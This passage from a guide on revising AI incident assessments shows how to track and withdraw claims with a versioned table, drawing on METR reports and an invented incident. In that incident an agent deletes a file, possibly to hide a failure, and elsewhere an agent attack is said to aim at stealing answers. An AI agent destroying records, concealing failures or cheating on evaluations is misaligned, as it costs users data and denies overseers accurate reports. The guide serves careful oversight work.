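A footnote in METR's Hugging Face report is a good short model of how to revise a finding. It gives the old view, the new evidence, the new view and the remaining doubt. The investigators were at first unsure whether each name on the message board belonged to a single agent. The fuller set of transcripts from their third visit made them more confident that it usually did, although there were some cases of mistaken identity.

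A table is easier to use when there are several claims. Suppose a month after the first report on the invented incident, the company gives the assessor the backup system's own log and the restored file. The transcript shows that the file had 240 entries just before the agent deleted it, but the restored file has 234.

| Claim | Version 1 | New evidence | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3: The company restored the file within an hour | Reported | The backup system's log | Observed |
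| C4: No records were lost | Inferred, with a reported premise | The restored file is six entries short | Withdrawn and replaced by C9 |
| C5: The agent wanted to hide a failure | Hypothesized | None | Unchanged |
| C9: The restored copy is incomplete | Not in version 1 | The two counts of entries | Inferred |

The row for C5 is worth including because readers would otherwise not know whether the assessor had reconsidered the motive. The assessor also has to recheck any conclusion that relied on C4, such as a statement that the incident had no lasting effects. C3 needs a row even though the claim was already right, because readers can now rely on it without trusting the company's answer.

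New evidence can also weaken a claim without changing its status. For example, the flawed SHADE-Arena score for Opus 4.6 still counted as observed after Anthropic told METR about the problems. In such a case, the notice should state that confidence in any conclusion drawn from the score has changed but the score's status has not.

Even a prominent correction may not reach everyone. Platformer corrected its account of the motive after METR's report came out, but CPO Magazine's article about the same report still describes the attack as an attempt "to simply steal the answers".

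Assessors should also put a notice at the top of the old version, with a link to the new one, because old links will keep bringing readers there. They should write to the developer and to any news outlet known to have quoted a withdrawn claim. If each claim has a code, the message can be short: "Your article cites C4, version 1. We have withdrawn that claim because the restored file is missing six entries."
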